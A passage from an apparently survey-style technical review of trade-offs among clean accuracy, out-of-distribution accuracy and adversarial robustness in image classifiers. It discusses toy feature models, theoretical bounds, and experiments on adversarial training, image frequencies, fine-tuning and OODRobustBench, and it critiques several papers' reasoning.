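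|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Spurious feature | 95% | 50% | 95% |
| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The ranking of the sources differs for each objective. For clean accuracy, the order from best to worst is weak, spurious, core. After the shift it is weak, core, spurious. Under attack it is spurious, core, weak. The core feature never ranks first, so a designer who judged models on one score at a time would never choose it.

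No way of combining the sources is best on every measure. Within the budget, an attacker can subtract $0.3y$ from each weak feature, which makes their mean zero for both labels, so they carry no information. When the core and spurious features agree, the best prediction is the label they share. When they disagree, the spurious feature is right about 77% of the time. Always following the spurious feature is therefore optimal under this attack and gives 95% accuracy. No classifier can have a higher robust accuracy, and one that reaches 95% must follow the spurious feature on practically every input, so its accuracy after the shift is 50%.

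A majority vote among the core feature, the spurious feature and the average of the weak ones has 99.2% clean accuracy, 92.4% after the shift and 80.8% under attack. Compared with the core feature alone, it loses about four points of robust accuracy but gains 14 points of clean accuracy and seven under shift. However, the vote has a weakness that can't be seen from these three separate scores: when the attack and the shift happen together, its accuracy falls to 42.6%, while the core feature stays at 85%.

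Whether adversarial training helps or harms under a shift depends partly on whether the spurious features are small enough for the attacker to erase. Suppose the spurious information came from 100 small features like the weak ones, with a correlation that disappeared after the shift. A model trained ordinarily would rely heavily on them, and the attack would reverse them. If the core feature were the only alternative, adversarial training would make the model use it instead, raising accuracy after the shift from 50% to 85%.

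### Shifts that robustness does cover

If each input from a new distribution $Q$ is an input from $P$ moved by at most $\varepsilon$, with its label unchanged, then accuracy on $Q$ is at least the robust accuracy on $P$, because the attacker could have made each of these changes. A slightly different camera sensor might produce a shift of this kind.

Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, developed this idea using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. If a model's loss changes little when someone perturbs its training inputs, their theorem bounds its loss on every distribution within a certain distance. The bound includes a term for the limited number $n$ of training examples, of order

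$$\sqrt{\frac{(2d)^{\,2D/r^2+1}}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of values in an input, $r$ the size of the shift and $D$ the largest l1 distance between two inputs. For CIFAR-10 pictures and a shift of 8/255, even $D=100$ would give an exponent above 200,000. No realistic number of photographs makes this bound informative. The simple guarantee in terms of true robust accuracy still holds, but researchers have to estimate that accuracy from data.

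Yi and colleagues note that their bounds do not apply to large shifts such as ImageNet-R, where most pixels differ between a photograph and a cartoon. Shifts in spurious features are often large too. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) explains that an attack keeps the test distribution within a small Wasserstein distance of the training distribution, whereas a change in a spurious feature can move it arbitrarily far. In the three-source example, the shift has to change the spurious feature by 2 in at least 45% of inputs, more than three times the attacker's budget. The spurious feature can therefore have 95% robust accuracy and still be 50% accurate after the shift.

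Another approach changes the attack so that it targets what a whole environment has in common. Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, compared two kinds of perturbation. For small budgets, ordinary adversarial training roughly adds the penalty

$$\varepsilon\,\mathbb E\big\|\nabla_x L\big\|$$

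to the loss, where $\nabla_x L$ records how the loss responds to each input value. If every picture in an environment must receive the same perturbation, the penalty becomes

$$\varepsilon\,\big\|\mathbb E\,\nabla_x L\big\|$$

Here the averaging comes first, so sensitivities that differ from picture to picture cancel out, leaving sensitivity to shared features, such as green grass behind every animal in one part of the training set. Xin and colleagues proved that this penalty is closely related to the one in invariant risk minimisation, a method for finding features on which the same final classifier works best in every training environment. In a test with randomised backgrounds, their method had 72.6% accuracy, against 71.9% for ordinary training. The difference is small, but protecting against separate perturbations of each picture is mathematically a different requirement from protecting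 against a changed background.

### Is there a three-way impossibility theorem?

As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a general theorem that a frozen predictor cannot have high clean, OOD and robust accuracy together. Results exist for particular distributions, and most concern two kinds of change to the input.

The closest result is in *Can we have it all?* (Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, 2021), which studies random rearrangements of an input as a simplified version of rotating or moving a picture. The paper modifies the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues so that the weak features follow a pattern of signs, which a rearrangement disrupts. The most accurate classifier on the original inputs scores at least 97% on them, but at most 85% after a rearrangement. Good clean accuracy therefore does not ensure good accuracy after the shift, even without an attacker.

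Kamath and colleagues also proved a limit on combining robustness to attacks with accuracy under rearrangement, but their stated bound is loose. If the strong feature is right 95% of the time, the bound allows a classifier with 99% accuracy under rearrangement to have up to 94.8% robust accuracy, almost as much as the strong feature gives alone.

The conflict between two types of attack is much sharper. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) used the original distribution of Tsipras and colleagues and added an l1 attacker with a budget of 2. Unlike the l-infinity attacker, the l1 attacker can reverse the strong feature, but it would need a budget of 600 to reverse 10,000 weak features with mean 0.03.

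Suppose the l-infinity attacker reverses the weak features of an input with label $+1$, and the l1 attacker reverses the strong feature of an input with label $-1$. The two altered inputs have the same distribution, with weak features pointing to $-1$ and a strong feature that usually points to $+1$, so any answer is wrong for one of the two labels. Averaged over the two attacks, any classifier therefore has an error of at least 50%, which is the error from always giving the same label. Tramèr and Boneh found a similar, slightly weaker limit for l-infinity attacks combined with rotations and translations. The corresponding proof in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) covers linear classifiers against an attacker who applies both changes to the same input.

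*TaFD* (2026) gives a related result for colour changes and small lp-norm perturbations. Requiring a model to be insensitive to colour raises the lowest achievable value of the leading term in its adversarial loss. The analysis is a first-order approximation around a perturbation budget of zero, so it describes how the conflict starts as the budget rises from zero but does not set a limit at the usual budgets.

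Theory about nonlinear networks and spurious features mostly does not include an attacker. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a network that must learn a rule combining two inputs while a simpler spurious feature is also available. It proves that the spurious feature dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible. The result concerns what ordinary training finds, so it supports the training claim but does not rule out a better function.

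A theorem that no classifier can do well on all three measures would be false if it covered every distribution. If one large core feature always gave the right label and no permitted perturbation could reverse it, a classifier using that feature would score 100% on all three. With the well-separated classes of Yang and colleagues, a classifier can likewise have perfect clean and robust accuracy. A theorem that allowed every possible shift would be true but trivial, because $Q$ could consist entirely of inputs that an imperfect classifier gets wrong. A useful theorem would have to cover only realistic shifts and show that photographs lack a core feature that is both reliable and hard to attack. Nobody has established that photographs lack such a feature.

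## Experiments that change the training of one network

Theories about core and spurious features are hard to check on photographs, because nobody can list the features a network uses. Researchers instead train one architecture on one training set in different ways and compare the results. Any difference beyond chance then comes from the training procedure. Explaining the difference is harder, because a new procedure changes many properties of a network at once.

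### Adversarial training and reliance on backgrounds

In the linear theory of Moayeri and colleagues, l2 adversarial training increases reliance on spurious features, while l-infinity training does so only when those features are large. They tested this on 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks that other researchers had published. For both ResNet-18 (18 layers) and ResNet-50 (50 layers), they used five networks trained with different l2 budgets, five with different l-infinity budgets, and an ordinary network for comparison. Clean accuracy fell steadily with larger budgets, as this selection shows.

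| Training | ResNet-18 clean accuracy | ResNet-50 clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.8% | 75.8% |
| l2, budget 0.25 | 67.4% | 74.1% |
| l2, budget 1 | 62.3% | 70.4% |
| l2, budget 5 | 45.6% | 56.1% |
| l-infinity, budget 0.5/255 | 66.1% | 73.7% |
| l-infinity, budget 2/255 | 59.6% | 69.1% |
| l-infinity, budget 8/255 | 42.1% | 54.5% |

A network that does worse on ordinary images will probably do worse on shifted ones too. To allow for this, Moayeri and colleagues divided each network's OOD accuracy by its clean accuracy. The ratio was roughly constant for ImageNet-C, but for ObjectNet it was lower in the adversarially trained networks. They argue that this is because corruptions damage the object and the background alike and leave the correlation between them intact, whereas ObjectNet's household photographs break it.

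Dividing by clean accuracy is a rough correction. If ObjectNet accuracy were always 40 points below clean accuracy, a network with 75% clean accuracy would have a ratio of 0.47 and one with 55% a ratio of 0.27, even if both relied on backgrounds equally. Ordinary networks with equally low clean accuracy would make a fairer comparison, but the two in the main test had 69.8% and 75.8%. ObjectNet also varies rotation and viewpoint, so backgrounds may not cause the whole drop.

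ImageNet-9 gives more direct evidence. It groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones and pastes each object onto a new background. In one version the background comes from another picture of the same class, and in another it comes from a picture of a random class. Both versions involve cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of a mismatched background. This difference was larger in nine of the ten l2 networks and five of the ten l-infinity networks than in the ordinary network of the same size. The relative drop in accuracy was 18.9% for the ResNet-50 with an l2 budget of 5 and 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

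Relative figures make the contrast look larger because the adversarially trained network starts from a lower accuracy. A fall from 90% to 81% and a fall from 60% to 51% are both nine points, but the relative losses are 10% and 15%. The lower starting accuracy cannot explain the whole contrast, because the two gaps would be equal in points only if the adversarially trained network started with about half the ordinary network's accuracy.

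Moayeri and colleagues also added noise to either the object or its surroundings and compared how much each kind of noise reduced accuracy. As the l2 budget rose, networks became less sensitive to the object relative to its surroundings, both on RIVAL10, which has ten classes, and on Salient ImageNet-1M, which has all 1,000 ImageNet classes. With l-infinity training, this happened only on RIVAL10. They suggest that backgrounds distinguish ten dissimilar classes more sharply than 1,000 similar ones, so an attacker needs a larger perturbation to make a RIVAL10 background misleading. That would fit their theory about the scale of spurious features, but they did not measure this scale in photographs. The RIVAL10 test also required a new final layer, so the number of classes was not the only difference between the two tests.

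On Waterbirds, they froze each network and trained only a new final layer to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They then compared accuracy on birds over their usual background and over the opposite one. All ten l2 networks and six of the ten l-infinity networks had a larger gap than the ordinary networks, and the gap grew almost steadily with the perturbation budget.

The attacks took place during the original ImageNet training, not on Waterbirds, and the final layer learned the correlation between birds and backgrounds from unaltered pictures. Adversarial training may have left the networks with poorer features for telling birds apart, in which case the final layer would give more weight to the background even if the network represented backgrounds no better than before. Either way, a user who adapts such a network to a new task gets a classifier that depends more on the background.

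Six other architectures, including a wider ResNet-50, gave broadly similar results, although l-infinity training seemed to reduce reliance on backgrounds in some of the wider networks.

### A spurious colour that raised robust accuracy

In another experiment, Moayeri and colleagues created the spurious feature themselves. They made most pictures in five CIFAR-10 classes redder and most pictures in the other five greener, and gave the remaining pictures the opposite tint. They then trained ResNet-18s in the ordinary way on versions of the dataset with different ratios of typical to opposite tints. At 1:1 the tint carried no information about the class, and at 19:1, 95% of pictures had the tint typical of their class.

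The test pictures kept the same ratio as the training pictures. A more reliable tint raised clean accuracy, and it raised accuracy under attack by up to four times as much. The size of the tint may explain the larger gain under attack. It adds 0.25 (about 64/255) to one colour channel on a scale from 0 to 1, and an attacker with the usual budget of 8/255 could undo only an eighth of that. The tint can't identify a class by itself, but it makes five of the ten labels unlikely, so the attacker has fewer wrong answers to aim for. Making pictures lighter or darker instead of tinting them had a similar effect.

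This is the study's clearest causal result because the researchers varied only the strength of the correlation. It contradicts the view that relying on spurious features always causes adversarial vulnerability. However, these networks had ordinary training, so the result does not show that adversarial training leads a network to use such features. The benefit also depends on the tint staying reliable after deployment.

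In a more realistic version with natural backgrounds, Moayeri and colleagues fine-tuned the adversarially trained networks on ImageNet-9 pictures with either matching or random backgrounds, then tested each network on the kind of picture it was fine-tuned on. Matching backgrounds improved accuracy with and without an attack, and the improvement was nearly always larger under attack.

### Image frequencies

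In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) investigated whether image frequencies explain why adversarial training helps with some corruptions and hurts with others. Backgrounds cannot explain this difference, since a corruption leaves the background in place.

Any picture is a sum of striped wave patterns of different widths and directions. Wide stripes are low frequencies and make up gradual changes, such as a bright sky above dark ground. Narrow stripes are high frequencies and make up edges and fine texture. The Fourier transform calculates how much of each pattern a picture contains. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies. Random noise contains all frequencies equally, so it has far more high-frequency content than a photograph. Fog and reduced contrast mainly change the low frequencies.

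Networks can classify pictures using only low or only high frequencies. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on filtered pictures. Accuracy was above 30% with only the lowest frequencies left, although the pictures looked like blobs of colour. It was above 50% with only high frequencies left, which made the pictures almost invisible to people.

They then compared three CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture: one with ordinary training, one trained on images with added Gaussian noise, and one with adversarial training. They added one wave pattern at a time to the images to see which frequencies caused each network to make errors. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The other two made far fewer errors at high frequencies and somewhat more at the lowest. With noise made only of very low frequencies, the ordinary network had less than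 half the error rate of the other two.

This suggests that training against noise or attacks teaches a network to ignore high frequencies and depend more on low ones. Such a network should do better when a corruption damages fine detail and worse in fog. To test this, Yin and colleagues also built a network with a front filter that removed high frequencies from every picture.

| CIFAR-10 pictures | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | High frequencies removed |
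|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 92.4% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 74.5% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 87.7% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 85.3% | 91.6% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 92.4% | 87.1% | 90.0% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 69.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 81.9% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 83.0% |

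The filtered network never trained on noise or attacks, but it showed much the same pattern of gains and losses. On ImageNet, removing low frequencies instead reversed the pattern. Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 64.6% in fog and from 44.5% to 49.1% under reduced contrast, but fell from 44.9% to 39.8% under Gaussian noise. Filtering changes the supposed cause directly, so these results are stronger evidence than the comparison of training methods alone.

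Whether adversarial training helps overall depends on how one combines the results across corruptions. It raised average accuracy from 77.3% to 81.0%, but it also raised mean corruption error, another common measure, from 100 to 108. This measure divides the error on each corruption by the ordinary network's error on the same corruption. The ordinary network's error in fog is only 10%, so the adversarially trained network's 27% counts as nearly a threefold increase.

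Frequency does not fully explain how training affects robustness. Yin and colleagues trained a network on artificial noise with the same frequency content as fog. It became more stable against low-frequency waves but did worse on fog. In the densest fog, its accuracy was 46.3%, against 74.3% for the ordinary network. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because most of the content of photographs is at low frequencies.

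An ordinary network is vulnerable to adversarial perturbations at almost every frequency, so filtering out fine detail does not make it robust. After adversarial training, the perturbations that still succeed are mostly low-frequency. The frequency account therefore explains the corruption results better than it explains robust accuracy.

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in how they were trained. Neither the networks' frequency biases nor their preference for shape over texture was enough to predict how well they generalised overall. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on the dataset and architecture as well as the training method, so a result from CIFAR-10 may not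 hold for larger photographs.

Training can also improve accuracy under noise without lowering it in fog. AutoAugment, a varied mixture of image transformations, raised accuracy to 78.3% under shot noise and 94.6% in fog, with clean accuracy at 96.9%. Yin and colleagues did not report this network's robust accuracy.

### The effect of the budget on corruptions

*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) is less favourable to adversarial training, reporting that the usual l-infinity version can greatly reduce accuracy on ImageNet-C, especially in fog and under reduced contrast. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) pointed out that earlier studies had used published networks trained with perturbation budgets meant for resisting attacks. They instead trained their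 own ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and varied the budget.

Ordinary training gave 74.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 95.1% on clean images. Adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 gave 73.8% on CIFAR-10-C, but a budget of 1/255 gave 82.7% and lowered clean accuracy only to 93.3%. The best l2 budget was 0.1, a fifth of the usual one, which gave 83.4% on corrupted images and 93.6% on clean ones. The CIFAR-10-C averages combine opposite effects on different corruptions.

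| Corruption | Ordinary training | l2 budget 0.01 | l2 budget 0.1 | l2 budget 0.5 | l2 budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 59.6% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| Glass blur | 56.6% | 62.7% | 77.2% | 81.5% | 76.7% |
| JPEG compression | 79.3% | 86.0% | 90.2% | 86.7% | 81.5% |
| Brightness | 93.3% | 93.2% | 92.0% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 72.3% | 63.5% | 50.5% | 44.0% |
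| Fog | 88.5% | 86.7% | 77.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 74.6% | 78.2% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 73.7% |

Accuracy in fog and under reduced contrast falls from the smallest budget onwards, as the frequency explanation predicts. Accuracy under noise, blur and compression rises quickly at first, then levels off and falls. The gains outweigh the losses at small budgets. At large budgets, the gains have stopped growing, the losses in fog and contrast continue, and accuracy also falls on easy corruptions such as brightness. Studies using different budgets can therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about average accuracy across corruptions.

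The average also depends on what the benchmark contains. At an l2 budget of 0.1, the three kinds of noise account for about two thirds of the net gain. A car maker concerned mainly with fog would have good reason to prefer the ordinary network.

Yin and colleagues' adversarially trained network beat their ordinary one on average. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, which is typical of a budget of 8/255, but Kireev and colleagues found a slight loss at that budget. The two groups used different networks and training settings. Their lists of 15 corruptions also differ: Yin and colleagues included speckle noise and Gaussian blur, where Kireev and colleagues had Gaussian noise and frost. The gains and losses are only a few points, so either the training setup or the choice of corruptions could matter.

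The gains at small budgets must come from the training changing which features the network uses, because stability within an l2 distance of 0.1 guarantees nothing further out, and most of these corruptions move a picture by more than ten times that distance. Training with Gaussian noise can do this at least as well. When Kireev and colleagues added noise to half of the pictures in each batch, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose to 85.0%, although this comparison is somewhat unfair because the test includes the same kind of noise. Adding noise to every picture gave only 80.5%, because the network adapted to that strength of noise and did worse with less of it.

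On larger photographs the benefit almost disappeared. On corrupted images from a 100-class version of ImageNet, accuracy was 47.5% with ordinary training, 47.7% with l-infinity training and 48.4% with l2 training, at the best budget for each. On the overlapping classes of ImageNet-R, all three networks scored 33.2%. On the overlapping classes of ImageNet-A, accuracy fell from 5.9% with ordinary training to 5.0% with l-infinity training and 5.5% with l2 training. Differences this small could come from the random starting weights. The large gain at small budgets has so far been shown only on CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions.

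The fog results also weaken the argument from ObjectNet. At an l2 budget of 0.1, clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points and accuracy in fog fell by 11, even though fog does not break the correlation between objects and backgrounds. An unusually large drop on shifted pictures is therefore not a sign that a network relies on backgrounds. Moayeri and colleagues were less likely to notice this because they tested the noise, blur and digital corruptions from ImageNet-C but not the weather group, which contains fog. Their tests with exchanged backgrounds do not have this problem.

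### Robustness during fine-tuning

Ordinary training can also make a network less robust as it becomes more accurate. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind OODRobustBench, tracked this during fine-tuning. They started with a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and relates them to one another, already trained on about 14 million ImageNet pictures. They then fine-tuned it for smaller tasks without adversarial training.

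The study compared seven ways of fine-tuning, with 231 models in all. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, and linear probing trains only the final layer. The other five methods, including BitFit, LoRA and Compacter, train only a small number of existing or added weights. The researchers tested each model throughout training, every 50 steps at first, using a 15-step PGD attack with an l-infinity budget of 1/255.

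On Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 classes, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps for several of the methods. Robust accuracy rose to about 25% near step 400 and then fell to about 10% by the end of training. The early rise is expected, because the new final layer starts with random weights and robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, but the later fall came while clean accuracy was still improving or holding steady.

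The attack probably did not cause this fall. PGD can overestimate robust accuracy when a network is very confident, and confidence usually grows during training, so a stronger attack would be more likely to show a larger fall than to remove it.

The conflict was sharper on harder tasks. On Caltech-256 and on two datasets of bird species and dog breeds, robust accuracy fell steeply while clean accuracy gained its last ten points. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy changed little while clean accuracy gained its last two points. Li and colleagues suggest that telling similar classes apart forces a network to use fine details that an attacker can easily alter. This is plausible, but the experiment does not show which features changed. Fine-tuning may also damage stable features learned earlier, which would produce the same curve.

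They support their explanation with a version of the weak-feature model of Tsipras and colleagues. For a classifier with $d$ weak features, where fine-tuning changes $k$ of the weights, they calculate how large the mean $\eta$ of each feature must be for 99% accuracy:

$$\eta\ \ge\ \frac{2.33}{\sqrt{k+d}}$$

This formula wrongly implies that changing more weights lets a classifier succeed with weaker and more fragile features. It treats the changed weights as if they added $k$ new independent features, but they act on features that the classifier already uses. If $k=d$, the change doubles every weight, which alters no prediction, so the minimum must stay at $2.33/\sqrt d$. The calculation therefore gives no reason to expect full fine-tuning to be less robust, though the measured curves do not depend on it.

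Li and colleagues compared the methods by taking the points in each training run that no other point beat on both clean and robust accuracy, and measuring the area under the resulting frontier. On CIFAR-10, BitFit had the largest area, 0.21, against 0.11 for full fine-tuning and 0.06 for linear probing. On Caltech-256, Compacter had the largest, 0.34, narrowly ahead of BitFit at 0.33. (The paper reports that Compacter was 57.5% above the average on Caltech-256, but its own figures give 24% there and 57.5% on the dog breeds.) The choice of method affects the tradeoff, but the ranking changes with the task.

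Li and colleagues measured OOD accuracy on DomainNet, which contains images of objects in six styles, including photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art. They fine-tuned on one style and tested on the other five. OOD accuracy rose with clean accuracy and then levelled off below it, without the large fall that robust accuracy showed on Caltech-256. At its peak, OOD accuracy averaged 73% with full fine-tuning and 61% with linear probing.

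They conclude that robustness to attacks and robustness to shifts depend on different mechanisms. However, they tested attacks on five datasets and shifts on a sixth, DomainNet, so no model in the study has all three scores. Robust accuracy might have changed differently on DomainNet. None of the models had adversarial training, so the study also doesn't show whether defending them would have lowered OOD accuracy.

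### An accuracy gain from inserted pixels

In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures by inserting rows and columns of constant-valued pixels between the original ones. A ResNet-18's clean accuracy rose from 90.47% to 95.63%, while its accuracy under a PGD attack fell from 0.07% to 0.00%. Resetting the inserted pixels to their constant value after the attack raised accuracy to 88.11%. They conclude that the network became more accurate by becoming extremely sensitive to the inserted pixels, and they believe this sensitivity is the vulnerability that accompanies higher accuracy.

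The experiment does not support this conclusion. The ordinary network had almost no robust accuracy to lose when its clean accuracy rose. The recovery is also misleading, because the attack was not designed for the reset. Much of PGD's perturbation fell on pixels that the researchers then restored. The reset would not undo an attack that changed only the original pixels, and Bai and colleagues did not report such an attack. BIM, a similar attack with ten steps, left 60.02% accuracy after the reset, whereas PGD left 88.11% despite having 20 steps. This difference is suspicious, because a longer attack should normally do more damage if it has the right target.

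In one setting, where the inserted pixels doubled the picture's width and height, clean accuracy rose to 95.13%, but resetting the inserted pixels left only 0.01% accuracy under PGD. The changes to the original pixels were enough to fool the network.

Another, simpler cause of the gain in clean accuracy may be the picture's larger size. The network's first layer moves across the picture two pixels at a time, which loses more detail in a small picture. The ResNet-18 of Kireev and colleagues reached 95.1% without inserted pixels.

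### What these experiments can isolate

Changing only the training procedure shows that it affects the scores, but it can do so in several ways. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, shifts the network towards low frequencies and may weaken the features that distinguish similar objects. Each of these could increase errors on unfamiliar backgrounds. Separating them requires changing the suspected cause directly, for example with a frequency filter or a tint of known strength. Another useful control would be an ordinary network whose training is stopped early, when its clean accuracy matches that of the adversarially trained one. If it lost just as much accuracy when backgrounds changed, lower clean accuracy would be enough to explain the loss. None of these studies included that control.

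These experiments are also evidence only about the training claim. A larger training set or a different method might shift the whole curve of scores across budgets.

Measurements of all three scores on the same networks are also scarce. Kireev and colleagues came closest. They tested some of their small-budget networks against l2 attacks and found them much more robust than the ordinary network. But they had chosen the budgets for accuracy on corrupted pictures, and the best budget for that was well below the one researchers normally use to make networks resist attacks.

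## Comparisons across many trained models

Researchers can collect hundreds of trained networks, built by different people for different purposes, and run the same tests on each to get all three scores.

### Accuracy on the line

The best-known result of this kind is that models with higher clean accuracy also tend to have higher OOD accuracy. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted the two accuracies against each other for many models and found that the points nearly always lay close to a straight line.

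The line is straight only after a change of scale. The probit function, written $\Phi^{-1}$, turns an accuracy into the point on a bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On this scale the trend is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{OOD})\ \approx\ a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Clean})+b$$

With $a=1$ and $b=-0.5$, for example, a model with 84.1% clean accuracy would have 69.1% OOD accuracy, and one with 97.7% would have 93.3%.

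Mania and Sra (2020) explained such lines by two conditions. Each input must be about as likely under the new distribution as under the old one, and a less accurate model must rarely be right where a more accurate one is wrong. A model that is right on every input another model gets right will do at least as well on any distribution over the same inputs. A shift that breaks a spurious correlation violates both conditions. For example, waterbirds on land are rare in training but common after the shift, and a model that ignores backgrounds may classify them correctly where a model with higher clean accuracy does not.

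Taori and colleagues (2020) used the trend as a baseline. They fitted a function $\beta$ that predicts OOD accuracy from clean accuracy, and defined a model's effective robustness as its departure from the prediction:

$$\mathrm{OOD}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{Clean}(f)\big)$$

If the line predicts 70% accuracy after the shift and a model scores 73%, its effective robustness is 3 points. This measure separates models that handle a shift unusually well from models that are more accurate overall. However, a model with poor clean accuracy can have high effective robustness and still make more errors after the shift than an ordinary model.

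### Datasets where one score falls as the other rises

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found several datasets where clean and OOD accuracy do not always rise together. On such datasets, a designer cannot ignore the shift and work on clean accuracy alone.

Teney and colleagues' main example is Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of lymph-node tissue in which a model must detect tumours. The training and OOD test images come from different hospitals. They took ten networks that the dataset's creators had trained from different random starting weights, and retrained only the final layer. They varied the random seed and trained for one to ten epochs (passes through the training data), which gave 1,000 classifiers. Among classifiers built on the same network, those with higher clean accuracy tended to have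 lower OOD accuracy. The pattern was faint in places because clean accuracy varied little.

To cover a wider range, they trained classifiers in groups of 24 with an extra penalty for similarity:

$$L_{\text{diversity}}=\sum_{x}\ \sum_{i<j}\nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h)$$

Here $h$ is the frozen network's internal representation of image $x$, and $g_i$ is the $i$-th classifier. The gradient $\nabla_h g_i$ measures how strongly each feature of $h$ affects that classifier's output. The dot product of two classifiers' gradients is large when they rely on the same features, so the penalty pushes them towards different ones. Many of the resulting classifiers had lower clean accuracy and higher OOD accuracy than classifiers trained in the ordinary way. On several of the networks, as clean accuracy increased, OOD accuracy first rose and then fell.

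Selecting models by clean accuracy hides this pattern. Suppose a training run passes through three stages, with clean and OOD accuracy of 92% and 80%, then 95% and 76%, then 97% and 70%. A researcher who keeps only the version with the best clean accuracy from each such run will plot the last stage and omit the other two. Teney and colleagues demonstrated the effect on their own data by keeping only classifiers trained for ten epochs and putting all ten networks in one plot. Clean accuracy was then almost constant while OOD accuracy varied widely, so the points formed a vertical line. Wenzel and colleagues (2022) had published the same vertical line for Camelyon17 in a large study that reported no tradeoffs.

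Inverse relations also appeared on four of five further datasets. On Waterbirds, where the OOD score was accuracy on the worst group, the inverse relation appeared both when the researchers retrained only a final layer and when they fine-tuned the whole network. Teney and colleagues also cite earlier work that found a subset of CIFAR-10 images on which more accurate classifiers do worse.

One informal suggestion is that the relation between clean and out-of-distribution accuracy depends on the size of the shift. A mild shift, such as from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, leaves most useful features useful, so the two accuracies rise together. A larger shift makes some of those features misleading, and the relation weakens or reverses. Under an extreme shift, every model does badly. More training data collected in the same way would not help much, because it would contain the same misleading correlations.

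Teney and colleagues also describe adversarial inputs as an extreme distribution shift, which would place the conflict between clean and robust accuracy in the same scheme. Their experiments did not include attacks, and the analogy is loose because attackers adapt their inputs to the model, unlike other sources of shift.

### What OODRobustBench measured

The most complete set of joint measurements comes from OODRobustBench, for which Li and colleagues tested 706 models. Of these, 396 were adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, 239 with an l2 budget of 0.5, and 56 on ImageNet with an l-infinity budget of 4/255. The other 15 were trained against corruptions or other kinds of attack. Li and colleagues downloaded 187 of the models and trained the rest.

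The benchmark has 23 dataset shifts: 15 corruptions, plus four natural shifts for each of its two datasets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The natural shifts for ImageNet are ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Those for CIFAR-10 are two newly collected versions of the dataset, a set of shrunken ImageNet photographs in the same ten classes, and a set of shrunken images from ImageNet-R, such as paintings and cartoons. The overall score is the average of the mean over natural shifts and the mean over corruptions, so each natural shift counts nearly four times as much as each corruption.

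Li and colleagues measured both OOD accuracy and robust accuracy on the shifted pictures. For robust accuracy, an attacker perturbs the foggy picture or the cartoon within the usual budget. The gap between the two accuracies can be very large, as in these CIFAR-10 models.

| CIFAR-10 model | Clean accuracy | OOD accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for corruptions | 96.56% | 83.54% | 1.00% | 0.50% |
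| Leading adversarially trained model | 93.25% | 76.04% | 70.76% | 44.49% |
| Adaptive smoothing | 95.23% | 79.09% | 69.50% | 43.32% |
| TRADES, 2019 | 84.92% | 66.51% | 52.68% | 31.68% |

The corruption-trained model from Diffenderfer and colleagues (2021) is more accurate than the leading adversarially trained model by 3.3 points on clean images and 7.5 points on out-of-distribution (OOD) images, but it is almost useless under attack. A corruption-trained model from Kireev and colleagues shows the same pattern, with 94.75% clean, 80.39% OOD and 0.16% robust accuracy. Good OOD accuracy therefore does not imply good robust accuracy at the standard budget.

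The 3.3-point difference in clean accuracy accounts for about 3.1 of the 7.5 points of difference in OOD accuracy, based on the line that Li and colleagues fitted to adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. One possible explanation for the other 4.4 points is that corruptions make up half of the OOD score, and Diffenderfer and colleagues built their model to handle corruptions. The comparison therefore does not show that adversarial training itself caused the remaining difference.

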